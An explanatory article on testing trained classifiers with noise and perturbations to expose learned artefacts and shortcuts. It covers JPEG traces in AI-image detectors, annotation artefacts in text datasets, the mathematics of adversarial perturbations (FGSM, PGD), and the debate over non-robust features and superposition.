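# Testing trained models with noise and perturbations to expose learned artefacts

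## What noise, perturbations and learned artefacts are

A neural network can learn an artefact from its training examples, meaning some accident of how people made or collected them that happens to go with the right answer. Perturbation testing can reveal this. The tester changes an input slightly, in a way that should not affect the correct answer, and checks whether the network's answer changes.

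Detectors of AI-generated images are a clear case. The GenImage dataset, which researchers use to train such detectors, pairs photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, with a roughly equal number of pictures from eight image generators. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) trained a standard image network, ResNet50, on GenImage and got near-perfect accuracy on new pictures from the same generator. They then re-saved the generated test pictures as JPEG files at quality 95, a level of compression hardly anyone would notice. The detector trained on pictures from the generator BigGAN now labelled all of them photographs. Averaged over every pairing of training generator and test generator, accuracy was 53.91%, where guessing gives about 50%.

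The network had learned to treat traces of compression as the mark of a photograph, because GenImage's photographs are JPEGs, most of them at quality 96, while its generated pictures are lossless PNGs. The same flaw still appears in one of the two collections in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), where all the real faces share one JPEG compression table and all the generated faces share another, so the file header alone is enough to tell them apart.

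### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | In images | In text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes | Names the animal in a photo | Decides whether one sentence contradicts another |
| Training set | The labelled examples from which the model learns | Photos with the animal's name attached | Sentence pairs marked "contradicts" or "follows" |
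| Test set | Examples that developers keep out of training to measure the model | Other photos from the same collection | Other pairs by the same writers |
| Clean accuracy | The share of unperturbed test inputs that the model gets right | Untouched photos with the right name | Untouched pairs with the right label |
| Perturbation | A deliberate change to an input that should leave the correct answer unchanged | Re-saving a photo at JPEG quality 95 | "Situated" in place of "located" |
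| Noise | A random perturbation, drawn without reference to the model | A small random number added to each pixel | Letters swapped at random |
| Worst-case (adversarial) perturbation | The most damaging change within a size limit | Invisible pixel changes, computed so that "panda" becomes something else | The one synonym, of all that fit, that flips the answer |
| Common corruption | A kind of damage met in ordinary use | Motion blur, fog, sensor noise | Typing and scanning errors |
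| Artefact | A regularity left by the way people made or collected the data, and no part of the task | JPEG traces on the photographs only | "Never" mostly in contradicting sentences |
| Shortcut | A decision rule that relies on an artefact and fails where the artefact no longer goes with the label | "JPEG traces, so a photograph" | "Contains 'never', so a contradiction" |

Noise and worst-case perturbations can be very different tests even when they are the same size. Noise is generated without reference to the model, while a worst-case perturbation comes from a search aimed at one particular model, often guided by its gradient, which gives the direction of change that raises the model's error fastest. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) expresses this as the difference between an average and a minimum. For a classifier f, an input x and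 its correct label y, clean accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y. Corruption robustness is the average, over many corruptions c, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y. Adversarial robustness is the lowest probability that f(x + δ) = y that an opponent can cause by choosing a change δ within a size limit. A network can have high corruption robustness and very low adversarial robustness.

The categories overlap a little. Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve, one for each pixel) also counts as a common corruption, because cameras produce something like it in poor light.

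### How an artefact becomes a shortcut

Ordinary test sets do not catch shortcuts because developers usually make them by splitting one collection at random, so any accidental pattern in the training examples also appears in the test examples. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once position no longer matched shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule a network has learned.

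They also describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so recognising the hospital was enough for a decent score.

The best-known text example comes from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Crowd workers read one sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true given the original, one that might be, and one that could not be. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers often used negation to write a contradiction, so "nobody", "no" and "never" became strong signs of the contradiction label. A classifier given only the workers' sentences got 67% right. Gururangan and colleagues point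 out that none of the individual pairs is wrong. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" does contradict a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks. The problem is that negation is disproportionately common in the contradictions.

An artefact is a pattern in the data, and finding one does not establish that a model uses it as a shortcut. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) reports that, in a widely used corpus of real and fake news, the name of a news agency appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. After Verma removed the name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles and trained again, the F1 score (which balances false alarms against missed cases) fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, because editorial style separates the two classes almost as well. A classifier can therefore score highly without the name, but the original one may still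 have relied on it. Testing that requires changing only the name in the original classifier's inputs.

An artefact can distort a test of a model that has not learned it. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) audits detectors that are not trained on real and fake examples, so they cannot have learned from GenImage's labels to associate JPEG traces with photographs. One of them still appeared to improve under heavy compression, because the photographs were already JPEGs and compression at first degraded them less than the PNG fakes.

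Some artefacts are invisible to people. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Using only those numbers, a simple classifier could identify which of six JPEG settings had been applied to an image, with more than 80% accuracy for the most sensitive encoders. The follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), deliberately created a shortcut by linking each ImageNet class to one of 22 JPEG settings and varying how often a training image got its class's setting rather than a random one. The stronger this link was, the more compression interfered with the trained network's answers. Accuracy fell on ordinary test images once the link was strong, but rose on test images compressed by the same scheme, so a tester with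 only the matching test set would have seen the model improve.

### Three reasons for failure

Suppose a network's accuracy drops under a perturbation. There are three possible explanations, and they can occur together.

The change may have destroyed the evidence for the right answer. Nobody can read a road sign that is blurred enough, or answer a question about a passage whose key sentence has been deleted. Detectors of generated images can lose their evidence after milder changes, because it is faint to begin with. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that the traces of one component of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 disappeared completely after routine processing such as compression, resizing and added noise.

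A perturbation can also leave the evidence in place but make the input unlike anything in training. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a flat average value. A ResNet-50 that scored 76.68% on clean images scored 0.5% on these, while new networks trained from scratch on images altered the same way scored 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had survived, but the original network had never been trained on pictures like these. The new networks may use evidence that the original ignored, so the comparison shows only that the answer could still be found in the images. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos (2018) reports that networks trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind but do extremely badly on others.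 For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, does not help with uniform noise, though both look like speckle to a person.

The remaining possibility is that the change removed a cue the model was using as a shortcut, and only this shows a learned artefact. A tester therefore learns little from a fall in accuracy alone. Much of the later work in perturbation testing (controls, changes to one suspected artefact at a time, retraining) is meant to distinguish a lost shortcut from destroyed evidence and from unfamiliar input.

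Grommelt and colleagues did that work for their detectors of generated pictures. JPEG compression might have removed the generators' traces, so they tested the detectors on photographs, which contain none. They started with uncompressed photographs of faces and compressed them by increasing amounts. The detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney correctly classified 80.45% of the uncompressed photographs, 94.84% at quality 95 and all of them at quality 60. The loss of generator traces cannot explain this improvement. They also retrained the detectors with both photographs and generated pictures compressed at quality 96. The new BigGAN detector performed almost as well on pictures compressed down to quality 60, which showed that the generated pictures had contained usable evidence all along.

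In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) trained three detectors on photographs and matching generated pictures, deliberately varying which images were compressed. They randomly compressed both classes for the first detector, only the photographs for the second, and only the generated pictures for the third. Each detector gives a picture a score from 0 (real) to 1 (generated), and they measured how much compression changed this score on average across a range of quality levels.

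| Training pictures | Shift on photographs | Shift on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random compression of both classes | +0.077 | −0.030 |
| Only the photographs compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 |
| Only the generated pictures compressed | +0.624 | +0.252 |

If compression only hides the evidence, the scores of real and fake pictures move closer together. In the two lopsided detectors, both sets of scores moved towards whichever class had been compressed in training. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because the two detectors gave very similar results when real and fake test pictures were equally compressed, even though their errors ran in opposite directions. A one-sided shift suggests a learned artefact but doesn't prove it. Some published detectors reacted more strongly to WebP, another compression format, than to JPEG, and Ricker and colleagues suspect this was because their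 training data contained no WebP pictures, which would make the format unfamiliar input.

With language models, testers can also keep the suspected cue and remove the meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a model "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the grammatical pattern of "Where is Paris located?" but makes no sense. The model still answered "France". They then trained OLMo-2 models further on facts, with a different sentence pattern for each subject, such as countries or genres. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 0.93 whether they replaced key words with synonyms or antonyms, but its score fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when they put a fact into another subject's pattern. The model had seen that pattern in training with other facts, so unfamiliarity is a weak explanation for the drop. With random words in the right pattern,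 the model scored only 0.13, so the Paris question is an extreme example.

### Kinds of synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data generated by a program rather than recorded by a camera or microphone or written by a person. The program, called a generator, adds its own artefacts to the data, and their form depends on how the generator works.

Generated data comes from a model that learned from examples, such as an image generator or a language model. Grommelt and colleagues review two sources of artefacts in generated pictures. In generative adversarial networks, an older design, the layers that enlarge the image leave a grid-like pattern in its frequency spectrum. Diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step, can copy artefacts from their training set. If they learned from JPEGs, their output carries JPEG-like traces even though nobody has compressed it.

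Rendered data comes from a graphics program that draws a scene from a description of its shapes, materials and lights. Possible artefacts include repeated textures and missing sensor noise. Simulated data comes from a program that computes how a process unfolds, producing, for example, the readings from a robot's joints or the echo of a voice in a room. Simplifications in the program's equations may also introduce artefacts. Some programs combine the two, such as a driving simulator that computes the traffic and then renders the view from the car.

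### Origins

People were fooling trained classifiers with small edits well before today's networks, and by 2004 spammers were adding "good words" to their messages to get past filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation too small to see could change a deep image network's answer, and they called such inputs adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first observation. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues gave the name "annotation artifacts" to the patterns that crowd workers leave in text. The ImageNet-C benchmark followed in 2019 and shifted attention from worst cases to ordinary damage, with 15 types of corruption at five strengths each. It showed that ResNet made far fewer errors on clean images than the older AlexNet but lost about as much accuracy under corruption. In 2020,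 Geirhos and colleagues grouped many of these failures under the name "shortcut learning" and pointed out that psychologists had met the same problem in animals, such as rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls but were actually smelling the paint.

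## How a trained network reacts to a small change in its input

A trained network is a fixed function from numbers to numbers, so calculus can predict fairly well how a small perturbation will change its output. Calculus also explains why a worst-case perturbation can have several hundred times the effect of random noise of the same size.

### The linear response

Treat the input as a list x of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel in a picture, or one for each sample in a sound recording. Let f(x) be the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so that the answer is correct as long as f(x) stays above zero. For a small perturbation δ,

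f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

The gradient ∇f(x) is another list of d numbers, each the rate at which f changes as one input value changes. The dot product of ∇f(x) and the perturbation δ multiplies each value's change by its rate and adds up the results. It equals ‖∇f(x)‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ, where the bars stand for length (the square root of the sum of squares) and θ is the angle between the perturbation and the gradient.

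The effect of a perturbation therefore depends on its direction as well as its size. A perturbation at right angles to the gradient leaves the output almost unchanged. One that points straight against the gradient lowers f by ‖∇f(x)‖ times its length, so it changes the network's answer once its length reaches about f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖. This length is roughly the distance from x to the decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes. The formula ignores the curvature of f, so it becomes less reliable as δ grows.

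### Why random noise does so little

Suppose δ has a fixed length ε and a random direction, with all directions equally likely. The squares of the direction's d components add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The squared component along the gradient also averages 1/d, because the same argument holds for any choice of axes. The typical change in f is therefore ε‖∇f(x)‖/√d, compared with ε‖∇f(x)‖ in the worst direction.

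A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Random noise therefore has to be about √d ≈ 388 times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the output as much.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the same relation holds for nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary is flat enough near the input. They also studied perturbations between random noise and the worst case, where someone picks m directions at random and searches for the most damaging combination of them. For an input with d dimensions, the perturbation needed is about √(d/m) times as long as the worst-case one. When m is 1% of d, it is only about ten times as long. Across four image networks, with m as low as d/100, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length.

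Fawzi and colleagues then tried perturbations that were far from random, allowing only mixtures of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", moved around and resized within the picture. The search still found a mixture that nobody could see and that made the network label the picture a pineapple. A fairly small family of patterns may therefore be enough for a tester to find a damaging change.

Errors under noise can also be used to estimate how close the nearest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a classifier whose boundary is exactly flat. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each pixel also has standard deviation σ along any single direction, including the direction of the boundary. If a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture get the wrong answer, the boundary must lie at a distance of

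−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below t. Take σ = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an error rate of 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has pictures with 3,072 values each, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 from the original. A network that gets 99% of these noisy copies right sounds sturdy, but it has an error about 24 times closer than the noise reached.

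Real networks come close to the flat-boundary prediction. Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test picture had a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its distance was close to the prediction for most pictures, though individual pictures can depart from it. For one photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong answer found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

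A related result holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier's error rate μ under this noise is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of a misclassified input. Worst-case errors can therefore be far from noisy pictures only if errors under noise are extremely rare.

### Finding the worst direction

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues described in 2015, computes a worst-case perturbation from a single gradient. It changes each input value by at most ε.

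1. Run the network on x and compute the loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. (Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights, which stay fixed here.)
3. Keep only the sign of each component, +1 or −1.
4. Move every value by ε in that direction, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), and clip anything that falls outside the normal range of brightness.

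The perturbation uses only the sign of each rate because ε limits how far each value can change. In the linear response, each value contributes its rate multiplied by its change, so the output increases most when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its rate's sign, however small the rate. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values. Suppose every rate has size 0.001 and ε is 0.01. If every change matches the sign of its rate, the output moves by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. If the signs of the changes are random, it typically moves by about 0.004.

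FGSM computes the gradient once and uses it for the whole change to the image, even though the gradient may change as the image does. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the standard method in 2018, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every value by a small step α according to its sign.
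3. Pull any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

The update is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. If the limit is on the total length of δ instead, each step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length α, and the projection shortens δ to length ε. To produce a particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that answer rather than raising it for the correct one.

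Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for small input changes that would make a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 predict a chosen wrong class. With a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255, a step size of α = 2/255 and ten steps, the search succeeded in 99.6% of attempts. A low success rate is weaker evidence of robustness than a high one is of vulnerability, because a badly set-up search can fail where a better one would succeed.

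### A worked example with one artefact

The gap between the effects of random noise and a worst-case perturbation comes from the number of input dimensions. The size of the gradient depends on what the network learned, including any artefacts. A model with two input features illustrates this.

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal chance. The core feature, which is what the task is about, equals y plus noise with standard deviation 1. The artefact equals 0.1y plus noise with standard deviation 0.01. The artefact's signal is ten times weaker than the core feature's, but its noise is a hundred times smaller. Synthetic data can easily contain features with this little noise, since no camera sensor has added any.

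The most accurate rule weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, a special case of the formula for two bell-shaped classes that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues analyse in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). For the core feature that gives 1/1² = 1, and for the artefact 0.1/0.01² = 1000. The model adds up

core + 1000 × artefact

and answers with the sign of the total. Its gradient is (1, 1000), so nearly all of its sensitivity is to the artefact.

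If y = +1, the total has a mean of 1 + 100 = 101. Its variance is 1 + 1000² × 0.01² = 101, so its standard deviation is 10.05. Accuracy is Φ(mean/standard deviation) = Φ(10.05), which is effectively 100%.

Adding noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each feature leaves the mean at 101 but raises the variance to (1 + 0.01) + 1000² × (0.0001 + 0.01) = 10,101. The resulting standard deviation is 100.5, and accuracy is Φ(1.005) = 84.3%. If the noise has standard deviation 0.3, the resulting standard deviation is 300.2 and accuracy is Φ(0.336) = 63.2%.

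An intervention is a perturbation that changes one suspected artefact and holds the rest of the input fixed. One example is setting the artefact's mean to zero while keeping its small noise. The mean of the total then falls from 101 to 1 and the standard deviation stays at 10.05, so accuracy is Φ(0.0995) = 54.0%.

For comparison, a model that uses only the core feature gets Φ(1) = 84.1% on clean data and barely reacts to these perturbations. The last column of the table shows a third model, retrained on data with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each feature. The artefact's variance in that data is 0.0101, so its weight falls to 0.1/0.0101 = 9.9. The core feature's weight is 1/1.01 = 0.99, exactly a tenth of the artefact's.

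| Test condition | Core and artefact, weights 1 and 1000 | Core only | Retrained with noise, weights 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | ≈100% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Noise of 0.1 on each feature | 84.3% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Noise of 0.3 on each feature | 63.2% | 83.1% | 73.5% |
| Artefact's mean set to zero | 54.0% | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| Worst-case change of up to 0.1 on each feature | 53.6% | 81.6% | 81.5% |

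At noise of 0.1, the first two models have almost the same accuracy. A tester can tell them apart by measuring how far each model's accuracy falls from its clean level, or by using stronger noise. The intervention separates them most clearly, because the core-only model does not react to it at all.

The fall from 100% to 84.3% also has two parts. The retrained model, which follows the best possible rule for data with noise of 0.1, gets 92.0%. About 8 points of the fall are therefore unavoidable, because the noise destroys some of the evidence in the artefact. The other 8 or so are lost because the original model puts too much weight on a feature that the noise has made unreliable.

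Retraining with noise reduces the model's reliance on the artefact but does not eliminate it. The retrained model's clean accuracy is 97.7%, well above the 84.1% achievable from the core feature alone, and the difference comes from the artefact. If the artefact pointed to the wrong label, with a mean of −0.1y, the two features would cancel in the retrained model and it would be right half the time, while the original model would almost always be wrong.

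√d has little to do with these results because there are only two features, but it matters a great deal in a picture, where an artefact can be spread over every pixel. Suppose a fixed pattern raises or lowers each of a picture's 150,528 pixel values by one grey level, 1/255. The pattern's total length is 388/255, or 1.52. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each value, about 25 grey levels, is easy to see, but its standard deviation along the pattern is also 0.1. A detector tuned to the pattern would therefore still have a signal about 15 times the size of the noise, whereas a change of one grey level on a single pixel would be too small to detect. A model can therefore stay accurate under heavy pixel noise and still depend on an artefact that is faint but widespread.

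### Sensitivity by frequency

A picture can also be written as a sum of waves, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change rapidly from pixel to pixel and carry edges and fine texture. The transform is convenient for describing artefacts that have no particular location, such as the grid that some image generators leave.

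Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how sensitive networks are to each wave separately. They scaled a single wave to a fixed length, randomly added it to or subtracted it from each colour channel of the test pictures, and recorded the error rate. They repeated this for each wave and plotted the error rates as a Fourier heat map, a square with the lowest frequencies in the middle and the highest at the edges. The colour of each point shows the error rate for one wave.

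An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. Two other networks, one trained with Gaussian noise and one with adversarial training (training on worst-case perturbations of the examples), made far fewer errors at high frequencies and somewhat more at the very lowest. To check this, Yin and colleagues filtered noise to a narrow frequency band and kept its norm fixed. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two in the lowest band, but did much worse in the high bands.

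The two-feature example suggests why. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, whereas photographs are strongest at low ones. Noise in training therefore obscures the high-frequency features first, as it obscured the artefact, and training shifts the weight to the low-frequency features. This helps against damage that is mostly high-frequency, such as sensor noise and many kinds of blur. It can reduce accuracy under fog and contrast changes, which act mainly at low frequencies, where the network now has most of its weight. On the most severe contrast corruption in a standard CIFAR-10 test, adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

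A network's reaction to a perturbation depends on the perturbation's structure as well as its frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that matched fog in strength at every frequency but lacked its structure. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog itself fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest setting and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe.

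Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) prove in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the Fourier transform of the input gradient is the gradient with respect to the strengths of the waves. One gradient per picture gives the sensitivity to every frequency at once, while a heat map needs a new round of tests for each wave. This linear approximation describes only very small changes, but the heat map can show the effect of larger ones. When the researchers averaged over 1,000 pictures, the sensitivity pattern was consistent from picture to picture but differed with the dataset, training method and network design. There is no single "normal" profile, so a suspicious profile is best compared with that of a network of the same design trained on different data.

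Sensitivity to high frequencies is not in itself a fault, because high-frequency detail carries real information, at least for pictures from the same collection as the training pictures. Yin and colleagues removed the low frequencies from ImageNet pictures, leaving detail that people could hardly see, and networks trained and tested on the results were still more than 50% accurate.

Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, looked for the frequencies that a trained network needs. They put an adjustable filter in front of the network and trained the filter to block as much as possible without changing the network's loss. Adversarial training shifted the essential frequencies downwards, in agreement with Yin and colleagues. Training on rescaled pictures also shifted them downwards, while training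 on rotated pictures shifted them upwards.

Karantzas and colleagues fitted a separate filter to each picture and its correct label. The filters let through only a few frequencies, and the filtered pictures looked like meaningless texture, yet the network performed as well as before. When the researchers kept only the frequencies that the filters had blocked, people could still recognise the pictures, but the network's performance fell by about 45%. This seems to be strong evidence that the network relies on something people do not use, although a filter fitted to the correct label could itself push the network towards that label.

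### Invisible features that predict the label

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that worst-case perturbations work because they change features that really predict the label. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. For inputs x with labels y = ±1, a feature g is useful if the average of y·g(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after the most damaging allowed change to each input. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. The artefact in the worked example is non-robust to changes of more than 0.1.

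Their main experiment started with a training picture, such as one of a dog. They picked another class, such as cat, and used PGD to find a tiny perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the picture as a cat. They saved the perturbed picture with the label "cat", although a person would still plainly see a dog, and did the same for every picture in the training set. Then they trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

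The new network learned something useful from the perturbations, which it should not have done if they were meaningless quirks of the first network. With the wrong class chosen at random, its accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and ordinary training gives 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, its accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

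In a harder version, every picture of a given class got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled horses. A network that learned the visible shapes would then call every dog in the test a horse and score close to zero. Networks trained this way scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the nine-class ImageNet, so they must have learned a good deal from what people could not see.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. They took a network that had been through adversarial training and recorded its internal response to each training picture. For each one, they then altered an unrelated picture until it produced the same response. Training an ordinary network on these rebuilt pictures gave it some robustness without adversarial training of its own. As a control, they rebuilt the pictures with an ordinary network instead. The table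 gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with worst-case perturbations limited to a total length of 0.25 or 0.5.

| Training data and method | Clean accuracy | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Pictures rebuilt with an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Pictures rebuilt with a robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
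| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

In the control, rebuilding the pictures did not by itself add robustness, which makes the result more convincing. At least part of the fragility therefore comes from the training data, and changing the data can reduce it.

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment, and published six replies with answers from the original team. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that all the experiments the commenters repeated held up, including those repeated by two people who were sceptical at first, and that the disagreement was over what the results meant.

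Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked whether the tiny perturbations had introduced faint traces of robust features. They had in the version with random wrong labels, where a linear model that could use only robust features scored 23.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test. In the harder version it scored 6.81%, below chance, so the 43.7% result is safer to rely on.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled pictures even without perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and had it label the CIFAR-10 training pictures. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 pictures that the first had labelled wrongly, keeping the wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test. On this view, a network's mistakes contain information about what it has learned, and a second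 network can learn from that information. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this restated their own claim. If the first network labels a horse as a frog because the background is green, the second learns that green suggests a frog, which is often true in CIFAR-10.

Nakkiran raised the strongest objection to a simple reading of the title. He changed the PGD step so that the perturbation had to fool one network while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starts, kept giving the correct answer. These perturbations fooled their target in 98.6% of attempts, almost as often as ordinary PGD, but they fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When he used them in the harder version of the relabelling experiment, the new network scored 2.5% on the ordinary test, compared with 23.7% with ordinary PGD. So a network also has weak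 points that don't correspond to anything useful in the data.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features to learn. Each picture was all black or all white, with some pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule can separate the two kinds even after changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on this data, and it was robust after one pass. Once it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test picture.

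Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such "bugs" exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They pointed out that networks also learn nothing from training on the perturbations that fail to fool other networks, which supports a link between the two properties. A tester can therefore try a worst-case perturbation on other networks trained on the same data. One that fools them too is more likely to involve something in the data, and one that fools only its target is probably a peculiarity of that network.

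None of this establishes that the invisible features are artefacts. Another of the replies, by Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks, treats non-robust features as one case of a general problem, in which models rely on superficial correlations. But the test pictures in these experiments came from the same collections as the training pictures, so a faint pattern that predicts "cat" in both could be the fine texture of fur, which is a real property of cats, or a trace of how someone gathered and shrank the photographs. Distinguishing the two requires using pictures from another source or altering the suspected trace.

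### Features that share a direction

More recent work looks for the cause inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions by giving them directions that partly overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose the features have strengths aᵢ and directions vᵢ, each of length 1. When a later layer reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

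The sum is interference, and it stays small on normal inputs because few features are active at once. An attacker can make it large by activating many features slightly. If 50 unrelated features each have a strength of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.1 with feature j, they add 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0 to feature j's reading, as much as feature j itself would add if fully present.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether packing more features into a network makes it easier to attack. They used small networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 internal units. As they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training made the networks pack in fewer features.

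In ResNet18, a full-size image network, Gorton and Lewis could show only that robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's internal activity into separate features, and used the reconstruction error as an indirect sign of superposition. Robust versions of ResNet18 gave lower errors. PGD perturbations also raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. Nobody has a way to adjust superposition directly in a network of this size, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network robust. They call superposition a major factor and leave open whether it is the main one.

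In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues used the overlaps between classes to predict the most effective perturbation, then compared it with the one produced by projected gradient descent (PGD). In small networks, the two pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example.

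They also suggest why one perturbation often fools several networks. When the input features were statistically independent, networks with different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of perturbations carried over from one network to another. Strong correlations in the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% carried over. Shared weaknesses can therefore come from the statistics of the training set, which fits what Ilyas and colleagues had found by other means.

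To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the final answer. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps predicted the side effects of an attack with a correlation of 0.89. For example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps implied. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. The two-dimensional version is an extreme case, and its accuracy on unperturbed images was only 58.7%. A similar effect appeared without a narrow layer when weight decay, a standard training setting that keeps weights small, led the network to use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only possible cause.

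*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) continues the debate in *Distill* over bugs and features. It separates perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

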